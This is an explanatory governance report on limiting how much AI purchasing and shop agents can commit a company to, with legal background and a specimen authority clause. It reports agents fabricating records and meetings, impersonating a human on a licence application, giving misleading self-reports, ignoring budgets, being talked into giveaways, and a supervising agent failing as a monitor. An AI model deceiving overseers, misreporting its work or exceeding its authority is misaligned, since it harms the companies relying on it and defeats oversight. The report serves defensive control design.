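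The shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026 is a small public example. The founders signed the lease themselves and gave the agent, Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and the $100,000. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had far too many candles because Luna kept ordering them. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. At the café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026) adds that it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas began displaying its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

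By late April the San Francisco shop had lost $13,000. The loss is weak evidence that the agent manages badly, since most new shops pay rent and wages before they have many customers. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), one of the founders says Luna has done well at setting prices and handling logistics. But the agent itself estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, and the shop had still not made a profit by August. The candles are better evidence of bad management, because the agent kept buying them when a shopkeeper would have looked at the shelves and stopped.

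Correcting an agent does not always stop the error either. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It offered prices without researching them, so it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent said it would eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

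Newer models and better tools helped. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding supervision was less successful. Anthropic installed a second agent as "CEO" with the power to approve financial decisions, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the CEO agent also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the CEO agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

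A company that uses one AI system to approve another's commitments could have the same problem, and a company that counted only discounts would have judged the CEO agent a success. The failure rates do not apply to an ordinary business, because Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent, Anthropic had added no special defences, and the models are several generations old.

### Commitments that outlast the error

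Some commitments that remain after someone suspends an agent end quickly, like an order for bearings that the manufacturer can pay for and use, but others last for months. Suppose 40 employees of the hypothetical manufacturer each have an AI office assistant, and each assistant accepts a $500-a-month subscription with a twelve-month minimum. The company owes $240,000 over the year, even if someone notices the mistake the next morning. No single charge is above $500, so a payment limit would not block them.

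The San Francisco shop has the same kind of fixed cost. Its three-year lease at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, nearly three times the money the agent received. People signed this lease, but when Luna got the staff schedule wrong in April and the shop had to close for three days, the rent was still due. Andon Labs also still owed the wages, because it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

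The cost of a contract can be even harder to predict. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree. The CEO agent proposed a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with the shop paying the employee the difference if onions cost more than that in January. The contract was worth only $260 at that price, but the shop's possible loss had no upper limit. It would have owed $260 if the price doubled and $780 if it quadrupled. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract for onions, and they dropped the plan only after another employee told them.

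The exposure formula uses an amount per item, which a contract like this doesn't have. Neither does an unlimited indemnity in a supplier's standard terms, which an office assistant can accept with the same click as the monthly fee.

### Manipulation by counterparties

Anthropic's employees talked the first Project Vend agent into giving them discount codes, lower prices after the fact and a free tungsten cube. Wall Street Journal reporters, who later tested a version in their newsroom, persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. These customers were mostly amusing themselves, but a supplier who learned that a purchasing agent gives way under pressure would have a financial reason to keep pressing.

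*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of synthetic customers, restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. Every model in the study had a strong bias towards the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a good one. If the manufacturer's agent had the same bias, a supplier could win orders just by automating its quotes, without pressing the agent or saying anything untrue.

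Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a less visible problem in a real market inside the company. Each of 69 employees received a $100 budget and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated for them on the office messaging system, without anyone approving the deals. In the run that led to real exchanges of goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

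Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market to compare its models. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People did not notice the difference and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one of these runs and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

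The participants were volunteers trading secondhand goods with colleagues, which is very different from industrial supply. But an agent that consistently negotiated badly would be expensive for the manufacturer. If it paid 1% too much on $75m of orders a year, the company would lose $750,000, or $15 on an average order. A buyer who reviewed the orders one at a time would probably approve them all. To find the loss, someone would have to compare the agent's prices with market prices over several months.

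*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested negotiations between AI agents in consumer markets and found that people with weaker agents faced significant losses against stronger ones. Some agents in those tests also disregarded budgets that their users had set, according to *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025). An agent may therefore ignore a spending limit that exists only in its instructions. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

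### Records that do not show who authorized what

The agents in these experiments produced records that would have misled a finance chief trying to find out who approved a bad commitment, and the system's own record is the obvious place for her to look.

Project Vend's CEO agent told the shopkeeper agent that all financial decisions required "CEO approval". A log of its decisions would show hundreds of approvals by the CEO, though no person gave any of them. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee called Mihir suggested one, and a colleague convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had voted for it. The shopkeeper then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to intervene.

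In the first phase, the agent recorded things that had not happened. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. Its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An auditor who found the note about the meeting filed in the right place, with plausible details, would have no reason to doubt it unless she checked with the security team.

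The Stockholm agent created a different kind of false record when it posed as an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. It did this because it predicted officials would prefer to deal with a person. Anyone who read the application would conclude that a named human had made it.

An agent can have written rules and fail to apply them. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the San Francisco shop and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If a director had asked in June whether the shop had an attendance policy, the truthful answer would have been yes, but that answer would not have shown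 whether Luna was applying it.

An agent's reports on its own performance can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the shop's agent, stated 13 days after the opening that revenue was growing. That may well have been true, but the shop lost $13,000 at about the same time.

### What the law expects of directors

US shareholders who want to hold directors responsible for a failure of control usually sue on the company's behalf, and Delaware law applies to most large companies. This claim is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company that had paid about $250m after employees broke the law on payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that alerts them to such problems. It also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to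 win.

In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable for failures of oversight if they utterly failed to set up any system of reports or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case had paid $50m for failing to report suspicious transactions, but its shareholders lost because the bank did have a reporting system, and the system's failure did not prove bad faith by the directors. The court treated such bad faith as disloyalty to the company, so a Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for it, as it can for carelessness.

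*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not require management to report on food safety and set aside no regular time to discuss it, and warnings that reached management never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company and the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no effort to oversee it. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled.

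Most successful oversight claims involve a company that broke the law. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, after shareholders sued over the company's losses on subprime mortgages. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds over a serious cyberattack on the software company, even though the committee responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly failed to report to the full board. On these precedents, shareholders would have little chance of holding directors liable if the company's AI purchasing agent had only bought too many bearings.

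The claim would be stronger if the agent had broken the law and the directors had ignored warnings about it. That is plausible, since the Project Vend agents nearly made an illegal contract, and the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A manufacturer's agent could break sanctions law by ordering from a sanctioned supplier, or buy a part that fails a safety standard. If the company makes brakes, a claim over such a part would closely resemble the one over listeria in ice cream.

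This matters to finance chiefs too, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas of responsibility.

English law is stricter on directors in one respect, because they can fall short through incompetence alone. The leading case concerns Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827m. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades, so he could hide his losses, and the bank kept sending him money from London without establishing why he needed it. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the court disqualified three former directors from managing companies. The judge held that directors may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and keep up enough knowledge of the business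 to do so. How much supervision is required depends on the facts, including the director's role.

No reported decision appears to have applied the Delaware oversight cases or *Barings* to an AI system that committed a company's money. A court would not have to extend the principle in *Barings* far to do so, although the judge was writing about delegation to lower-level managers and software is not a manager. The manufacturer's board delegated purchasing to a purchasing director, who chose to use an agent, and the board still has to supervise the director. Barings had also failed to maintain segregation of duties, and a company that uses an agent can just as easily fail to maintain it.

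Directors are unlikely to have to pay damages, especially in Delaware. That low risk is a poor guide to how much attention the subject deserves, because most of the ways a company could lose $9m in an hour would not make any director liable.

### The case for leaving it to management

There is a good argument that unreviewed commitments are mostly not the board's business. Reviewing the manufacturer's 50,000 orders a year at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, a full-time job for one person, and most of those orders are for bearings. Directors meet perhaps eight times a year and know less about these purchases than the buyers do. Boards have always let employees commit small amounts without asking, and a small order is no more important when software places it.

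The experiments also offer some support for this view. Participants in Project Deal rated the average deal as fair to both sides, and 46% of those asked would pay for a similar service. The typical deal was worth about $20, so the owner of the second snowboard was not greatly harmed. Anthropic reasonably points out that companies may adopt an imperfect AI manager if it performs about as well as a person and costs less. Human judgment did not save Barings, and a human technician missed Knight's eighth server. At the hypothetical manufacturer, the $40,000 order was possible because a manager forgot something.

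The experimenters also left out many controls that a normal company would have. Anthropic warns that Project Deal, in which agents never consulted the people they represented, is not a model for real use. Even in Project Vend, the second-phase agent could not pay for stock itself and had to go through a person. Most of the trouble came from what it could do alone, such as granting refunds and agreeing to terms.

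These are good reasons for the board to stay out of individual orders, and probably out of the choice of software, but they don't address the total the company could commit. A purchasing director can decide that a limit of $25,000 per order is sensible, and an engineer can decide that the ordering software should accept an order every ten seconds, without either of them deciding to put a year's profit at risk in an afternoon. The board is the right body to set how much the company may put at risk in this way and to ask for evidence that the real figure is lower, and management can do the rest.

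### A test for when the matter reaches the board

Management should use the exposure formula to calculate, for each system that can commit the company's money without prior review, the most it could commit before someone stopped it. If that amount is above a limit the board has set in advance, the board should either approve the arrangement or have management change it. If it is below the limit, management can decide and report the figure.

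Audit materiality is a reasonable starting figure because the company already calculates it and the audit committee understands it. A company that is short of cash should choose a lower figure. Orders worth $2m that fall due in 30 days could be dangerous for a business with $3m in the bank, even if its profits look healthy.

The table applies a $2m threshold to two of the hypothetical manufacturer's systems. It assumes that each fault affects every transaction, and it counts working hours.

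| Fault | Amount per item | Items per hour | Hours until someone stops it | Exposure | To the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent sends an order at its limit every ten seconds | $25,000 | 360 | 1 | $9m | Yes |
| The same fault, but the ordering software accepts at most 30 orders an hour | $25,000 | 30 | 2 | $1.5m | No |
| The customer-service agent promises $300 to everyone who complains, and finance checks once a month | $300 | 20 | 160 | $960,000 | No |
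| The same promise, but finance checks once a quarter | $300 | 20 | 480 | $2.88m | Yes |

The refunds are easy to overlook because each is much smaller than a purchase order, but finance takes so long to find them that their total can pass the threshold. Checking monthly instead of quarterly brings the total back below the threshold without any change to the agent. For the purchasing agent, the easiest fix is probably a lower rate or a cumulative cap, which the next section covers.

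The number of hours is the easiest figure to get wrong, because people tend to enter how long it should take to stop the system. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its system, during market hours and with technical staff working on the problem. A company that has never tried to stop its agent should use the longest period when nobody is watching it, which might be a weekend. If management cannot say how long that is, or which systems can commit the company, the matter should go to the board and stay there until management can.

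Some commitments should go to the board whatever figure the formula gives. An unlimited indemnity has no amount to multiply, so the board should either reserve such terms for human review or knowingly accept them without it. A credible warning that an agent has broken the law should also reach the directors, even if the amount is $260, because a failure of control becomes a case against the board when directors ignore such warnings. Insurance might pay for part of a loss, as a later section discusses, but the board should not deduct it from the exposure figure it compares with its threshold.

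Management also needs to repeat the calculation whenever someone changes a setting. When the manager raised the purchasing agent's limit to $50,000 for one urgent order, the worst case in the first row of the table doubled to $18m an hour and stayed there for a week without anyone telling the board.

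## Deciding which commitments need a person's approval

Once a board has decided how much the company may put at risk, someone has to turn that figure into rules for each AI system. The natural place for them is the delegation of authority, which already sets such rules for employees but usually doesn't cover software. Under the *Authority Delegations Policy* (2023) of Service Stream, an Australian contractor, the board delegates day-to-day matters to the managing director, who delegates in turn to "Executives and other responsible staff". An AI agent is neither, so wording like this gives it no authority, but it doesn't clearly stop staff from letting an agent place orders.

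The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry standards group, explains that this gap matters because people generally understand that being able to do something is different from having permission to do it, but software without explicit limits will do whatever it can. The $40,000 order happened because only the limit in the ordering software had any effect on the agent.

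### What an entry for an AI system should contain

The law firm Baker Botts suggests in *When AI Agents Misbehave* that companies take as much care over deploying an agent as over hiring an employee with signing authority. The written limits on an agent's authority need more detail than an employee's, though, because a newly hired buyer would already know much of what they have to spell out for an agent.

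A delegation of authority should start by naming one system, identified by the login it uses, and one accountable officer. The main official guidance on this, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The delegation should be stricter and name a person, because a department cannot answer the audit committee's questions. Thoughtworks also recommends naming an executive and having people write the agent's mandate. Its example mandate, to buy eco-friendly office supplies within Western Europe, is narrow enough for someone to notice when an order falls outside it.

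IMDA's rule of thumb is that the officer should not give the agent more power than she has. It is a good rule, but it leaves out volume. A buyer with a $25,000 limit who places ten orders can commit at most $250,000 a day, while an agent with the same limit that places 200 can commit $5m a day.

Under a Stanford University rule, a person has no authority to make a set of financial commitments if she can reasonably expect their total, over this fiscal year or later ones, to exceed her signing limit. Likewise, whoever grants a standing approval should need authority for the expected yearly total of the commitments it covers. At the hypothetical manufacturer, that total is large enough that only the board could grant the approval.

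The entry should then list the types of commitment the agent may make, and rule out everything else. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), a letter to the senior officials who answer for UK government spending, describes a system with different limits for different types of spending. A manufacturer could do the same, allowing its agent $5,000 for stock parts and nothing for software or services. The list also depends on what counts as a commitment. Emory University's *Contract Approval and Signature Authority* covers any written arrangement that "creates, or may create, a financial obligation, legal commitment, or institutional risk". Under that definition, an AI office assistant may need approval even to accept the terms of a free service.

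The entry must set a limit per order and a cumulative cap, and explain how to value a commitment. A subscription at $500 a month with a twelve-month minimum is a $6,000 commitment, even though the first charge is $500. The simplest rule for counterparties is a list of approved suppliers that the agent cannot change.

Finally, an agent's authority should expire. IMDA's revised framework, published in May 2026, adds that this authority should generally last for a set time or a single session, and that the agent should not be able to transfer it. Emory University already puts a time limit on the authority it delegates to people. Its existing delegation letters all expire on 1 January 2027, when new ones take effect.

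In one of the revised framework's case studies, the spending limit expires much sooner. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new digital credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. This is the company's own account of its system, but the design would have prevented the manufacturer's $40,000 order, because a limit raised for one purchase would have expired with that purchase.

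It also helps to record on each order the entry that authorized it. HM Treasury asks departments to code payments in their finance systems to the relevant delegation, which makes it much easier to total the payments made under each one.

### Three policies, and the best case for each

#### No commitment without prior review

The best argument for reviewing every commitment is that the rule is simple. Nobody has to classify orders or choose a threshold, and a single order without a reviewer's name on it proves that the control has failed. Reviewing everything is also the only policy that lets a board say that a person looks at every commitment before it takes effect.

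Having a person review every order costs less than critics suggest. If the reviewer of the manufacturer's 50,000 orders a year costs $100,000 a year to employ, each review costs $2, and the total is about 0.13% of the $75m that the agent spends. Most orders for bearings can wait until morning, so the delay would seldom matter to the manufacturer, but it would matter to a company that buys electricity by the hour.

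Review also limits how fast a faulty agent can commit money. A person who spends two minutes on each order can release 30 an hour. Even if she approved every order, each at the $25,000 limit, the company would commit $750,000 an hour, compared with the $9m the agent could commit by itself.

The policy's weakness is that it relies on a reviewer paying attention to the two-hundredth order of the day, when most orders are small and correct. (A later section covers how often reviewers catch errors.) An agent that placed ten times as many orders would also need ten reviewers instead of one, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

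#### Standing approval within limits

One argument for standing approval is that it makes better use of reviewers' time. A reviewer who spends two hours a day on the manufacturer's twelve largest orders can give each one ten minutes. If she had to review all 200, she would have 36 seconds for each.

The policy also lets the board know the worst case in advance, because a cap limits the loss however alert the reviewer is that day. Prior review of every commitment doesn't provide that certainty. KPMG argues that autonomy becomes an advantage when the boundaries are clear and the oversight is active. It asks directors to check that someone is accountable for supervising each system, and that management has tested how to override it and shut it down.

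The drawback of approval limits is that the company knowingly lets some commitments through without a person seeing them. The company also has to set the limits correctly, and every limit gives someone a reason to stay just below it.

#### Governing the objective

Sharma takes a different approach in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article the World Economic Forum published in April 2026. He argues that boards cannot follow thousands of small decisions in real time and should govern the system's goals instead. He calls this auditing "the reward, not the route". The views are his own, not the Forum's.

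His best example is a purchasing agent whose objective is to cut costs. It renegotiates with every supplier, gains a little each time and eventually drives a critical supplier out of business, which disrupts the supply chain. The other two policies would not prevent this, because each new price would look like a good deal to a reviewer and spending less would not trigger a spending cap. Someone has to check whether paying as little as possible is the right objective.

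Governing objectives has serious problems as the only policy, though. The $24,000 bearing order came from a misread stock record, and the agent would have made the same mistake with a perfect objective. Sharma says that autonomous agents rarely fail by breaking down and usually fail by pursuing a flawed measure very competently, but he offers no evidence. The surplus candles in San Francisco and the metal cubes that Anthropic's shop sold below cost look much more like ordinary incompetence.

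A company that buys an agent also has little control over its "reward", the score a developer uses to train a machine learning system. The developer of the underlying model has usually done that training long before a manufacturer signs up. The manufacturer writes the agent's instructions and chooses how to judge the results. Instructions are a weak control, as the ignored budgets in the negotiation experiments showed.

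In practice, Sharma's proposal adds a review of objectives to some form of standing approval. He wants "legible friction", meaning set points where a high-stakes action has to wait for a person to authorize it. He also suggests a drill in which management must defend a single decision by an agent as if under legal scrutiny, which would involve auditing the route the agent took as well as its objectives.

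#### How they compare

The table applies each policy to the hypothetical manufacturer's 200 orders a day, assuming each review takes two minutes. The part after next explains the $500,000 figure.

| Policy | Reviewing time per year | Speed | Most that the agent could commit unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every order | About 1,700 hours | Every order waits for a buyer | Nothing, if there is no way round the review |
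| Standing approval up to $5,000, with a daily cap of $250,000 | About 100 hours | 188 orders go out at once and 12 wait | $500,000, if someone finds the fault within two days |
| Governing the objective only | None for individual orders; a few days a quarter to check results | Every order goes out at once | No ceiling; $9m an hour with the fault described earlier |

For a company like this one, standing approval within limits is the best rule for routine orders. A person should still review commitments that could do unusual damage before the agent makes them. Every few months, the purchasing director should check whether the agent's objective is still sensible, partly by asking the most important suppliers how they are doing.

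A board that chooses this combination can claim only that there is a limit on the total amount AI systems can commit without human review, and that a person always reviews certain kinds of commitment. It should make the claim in those words.

### What Singapore's framework recommends

The Singapore framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The original version, from January 2026, recommends three kinds of limit. An agent should have only the tools and data its task needs. Where the task follows a process, the agent should have to follow a set procedure instead of planning every step itself. And the organisation should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and contain the damage.

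IMDA also lists points at which a person's approval may be necessary:

- **High-stakes actions**, including any that may trigger liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as making a payment or sending a communication.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Boundaries that users set for themselves**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

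IMDA's framework allows a threshold for human approval and lets the company choose the figure. Read strictly, the first two examples in its list would require a person to approve every purchase order, since any order creates a liability. But the list gives examples of what checkpoints "can include", and elsewhere IMDA describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

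Unusual behaviour is the most useful category to add to an ordinary delegation, because it catches errors that a threshold misses. Suppose the plant needs $400 worth of seals and the agent orders $4,000 worth. The order is below a $5,000 threshold, but it is ten times the normal size for that part. A rule that holds any order more than three times the median for that part would send it to a buyer.

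The May revision adds that the system should refuse by default if the reviewers are unreachable or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. Letting an order through after an hour without an answer would give the reviewer a chance to object but would not ensure prior review, because an order raised at midnight would go out with nobody having seen it.

In the revision, IMDA also describes how Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, graded its own IT support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

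Purchases would score worse than password resets on reversibility, and the revision gives entering into a contract or sale as an example of something that may be hard to reverse. But some purchases are easier to reverse than others. If a supplier takes back standard bearings for a small fee, ordering too many costs little. Nobody will take back a shaft machined to the manufacturer's own drawing, so the manufacturer could reasonably require review of every order for custom parts, even a $900 one.

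### Thresholds and caps at the hypothetical manufacturer

The manufacturer's 200 daily orders fall into three groups. The table shows what a buyer would gain by reviewing each group, again assuming two minutes per order.

| Orders | Number per day | Average | Total value | Share of value | Review time | Value reviewed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $5,000 | 12 | $11,300 | $135,600 | 45% | 24 minutes | $5,650 |
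| $1,000 to $5,000 | 48 | $2,250 | $108,000 | 36% | 96 minutes | $1,125 |
| Below $1,000 | 140 | $400 | $56,000 | 19% | 280 minutes | $200 |

If the buyer reviews only orders above $5,000, that means 12 reviews a day, covering about 45% of the value. The other 188 orders, worth about $164,000 a day, go out unreviewed. With a threshold of $1,000, the buyer would spend about two hours a day on 60 reviews and cover 81% of the value. That may well be worth the time while the agent is new. Reviewing the 140 smallest orders as well would take longer than reviewing the other 60, for less than a fifth of the value.

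Over 250 working days, the $164,000 adds up to $41m, slightly more than the company's annual pre-tax profit. Under the principle in Stanford University's rule, the person who grants the standing approval must have authority for that yearly total.

#### How fifteen small orders get past the threshold

A threshold applies to each order separately. Suppose the agent places fifteen $4,000 orders with the same supplier in one day. Together they commit $60,000, but no buyer sees them because each is below the $5,000 threshold. The ordering software would have blocked a single $60,000 order.

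Auditors call this order splitting, and they usually look for an employee who does it to avoid a limit. An agent can do it by accident. If the stock record does not update after an order, the agent may find the same shortage every half hour and order again each time. A supplier who knew about the threshold could also invite split orders by offering goods in $4,000 lots.

A cumulative cap for each supplier limits how much an AI system can commit through small orders without review. If the manufacturer allows $10,000 of unreviewed orders per supplier in any 24 hours, and the AI system tries to place fifteen $4,000 orders with one supplier, the first two go out. The third would bring the total to $12,000, so the software holds it and the next twelve for a buyer. The company has then committed $8,000 instead of $60,000. The buyer should see all thirteen held orders together with the running total,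 because each would look harmless alone. A supplier that regularly receives more than $10,000 of small orders a day will need a higher cap.

If the faulty orders go to five suppliers, three to each, the supplier cap holds back only the third order to each supplier. The other ten, worth $40,000, go out. A slower fault could also send the same supplier two orders a day and reach $60,000 in eight working days, so the manufacturer should also add up orders by part and by supplier over a month. Suppliers under common ownership should share one cap.

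#### What the daily cap does

A cap on the total value of unreviewed orders limits the possible loss. The manufacturer sets it at $250,000 in any 24 hours, about 50% above the usual $164,000, so that a busy day doesn't stop the plant. Once the agent reaches the cap, a buyer reviews every further order until the 24-hour total falls below it.

The daily cap alone would not have caught the fifteen orders, because on an ordinary day they would have brought the total to $224,000, below the $250,000 limit. A lower cap would catch more faults but would also delay more genuine orders, and if it stops the agent every week, staff will soon ask for a higher one. The supplier cap is meant to catch the fault early, while the daily cap limits the damage if nothing else catches it.

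With a daily cap, the exposure formula becomes very simple. If someone finds the fault and stops the agent within two days, the most that the agent can have committed without review is:

$250,000 × 2 days = $500,000

That is a quarter of the $2m threshold for taking the matter to the board, and it includes the genuine orders placed in the same two days. The amount no longer depends on how fast the agent works.

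A daily cap of $250,000 limits an agent to $500,000 in two days only if the cap applies to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an agent stopped on Wednesday afternoon could have committed up to $750,000 in the previous two days, using what remained of Monday's allowance and all of Tuesday's and Wednesday's. If the agent works at weekends, the two days have to be calendar days, not working days. If the company runs several agents, they need a shared cap, because five agents with $250,000 each could commit $2.5m in two days.

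Management also has to prove that people would notice a mistake within two days. A daily check would probably find a burst of duplicate orders, but it could easily miss a steady 1% overpayment like the one described earlier.

### Why price is a poor test on its own

All these limits are based on the assumption that the price of an order is roughly what the company could lose. That is true of bearings bought on familiar terms, but it can be badly wrong for other contracts.

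**Automatic renewals** can commit a company to more than the price of the first order. An office assistant subscribes to a design tool for $3,000. The terms renew the contract for three more years at $9,000 a year unless the customer cancels 90 days before the first year ends. The full commitment is $30,000, but a $5,000 approval threshold would let it through if it counted only the first payment. Nobody places an order on the day of renewal, so an approval rule for orders would not apply then either. W3C, which sets web standards, counts any renewal, extension or amendment as a contract in its *Contract approval and signatory authority policy*. A company that does the same should also make someone responsible for each cancellation date.

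The terms for a $200 piece of software may require the customer to indemnify the vendor against lawsuits over how the customer used it, and a single lawsuit could cost far more than $200.

A supplier offers the purchasing agent 2% off a $2,000 order in return for exclusivity, meaning the manufacturer must buy all its bearings from that supplier for a year. The agent saves $40. If the manufacturer spends $3m a year on bearings and a competitor would have charged 5% less, the deal costs it $150,000. It also has no other supplier if this one runs out.

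The danger of **unlimited liability** usually arises when the company is selling. Suppose the manufacturer's sales system accepts a $3,000 order for parts on the customer's terms, which remove the usual limit on damages. If a defective part stops the customer's production line for ten days at $100,000 a day, the customer could claim $1m.

Thoughtworks proposes a list of forbidden clauses. Software scans a draft contract for terms such as unlimited liability, foreign arbitration or the transfer of intellectual property, and stops the negotiation so a person can review it. This is useful as a second check, but the scanner has to recognize every dangerous clause, however the supplier's lawyers word it. A list of permitted terms is safer for a purchasing agent. The agent may order under contracts that the company's lawyers have already accepted, and anything with new terms goes to a person. The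 software then only has to check whether the terms are on the list. This fits IMDA's revision, which favors fixed rules over safeguards that depend on a model's judgment.

Organisations have long had rules of this kind for people. Under the delegation matrix of the UK's state-owned Post Office (2025), any proposal to create a subsidiary goes to the board and then to the shareholder, with no amount below which managers can decide. HM Treasury's April 2026 guidance explains how officials should interpret "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, a test based on the kind of spending. "Repercussive" broadly means that the spending may have consequences for other parts of the public sector. An AI agent would probably be bad at judging whether a contract is contentious, so a company should replace such words with a list of specific kinds of commitment before applying the rule to software.

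### A specimen clause

This clause is for the hypothetical manufacturer's purchasing agent. A company's lawyers would have to adapt it, and the ordering software would have to enforce it. The next section covers enforcement. The clause does not bind suppliers who don't know about it.

> **Authority of the AI purchasing agent.** This entry applies only to the purchasing agent that uses the login PA-01, and the purchasing director is accountable to the board for everything the agent orders. The agent may commit the company only by ordering standard stock parts for delivery within 90 days, from suppliers on the approved list, on terms that the general counsel has accepted in writing. It may send an order without prior review only if (a) the order is worth $5,000 or less; (b) the order brings the agent's unreviewed orders with that supplier, and with companies under the same ownership, to no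 more than $10,000 in any 24 hours; (c) the order brings the unreviewed commitments of all the company's AI systems to no more than $250,000 in any 24 hours; and (d) the quantity is no more than three times the median of the last twelve orders for the same part. A buyer with sufficient authority must examine and approve any other permitted order before the agent sends it, and the order waits if no buyer responds. The agent may not send an order above $25,000 even with approval. The value of an order is the most that the company could have to pay under it, including delivery, minimum terms and renewals, and orders that meet the same need count as one order. Whatever the price, only an employee with authority under another part of this document may agree to an automatic renewal, an indemnity, exclusivity, a minimum purchase, unlimited liability, a loan or guarantee, a transfer of intellectual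 property, the settlement of a claim, or any commitment whose value nobody can calculate. Only such an employee may add a supplier to the approved list or change a supplier's bank details. This authority ends on 30 June 2027 unless the board renews it, and the agent may not pass any of it to another system or person. The finance chief may raise the $25,000 limit for up to seven days, after which the ordering software must restore it automatically, but only the board may raise the limits in (a) to (d). If anyone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, every order needs prior review until the purchasing director has approved the change in writing. Each order must carry the number of this entry, and a finance employee who does not report to the purchasing director must check the unreviewed orders within 24 hours, including at weekends if the agent is running. Any buyer or member of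 the finance department may suspend the agent without permission, but only the purchasing director and the finance chief, acting together, may restart it. Every quarter the purchasing director must report to the finance chief on whether the agent's instructions still serve the company, including their effect on prices, stock levels and the suppliers that the company could not easily replace.

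## Finding and closing every route to a commitment

The specimen clause limits only one purchasing agent using one login, so it has no effect on an AI office assistant with a company card or a tool that an employee connected to the ordering software without telling anyone. Before the hypothetical manufacturer can assure its board about AI systems in general, it needs to list every route by which one could commit the company's money and put a control on each.

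Bank payments and purchase orders are the obvious routes, but it is easier to forget a cloud account that charges by the hour or a chat window where customers ask for refunds.

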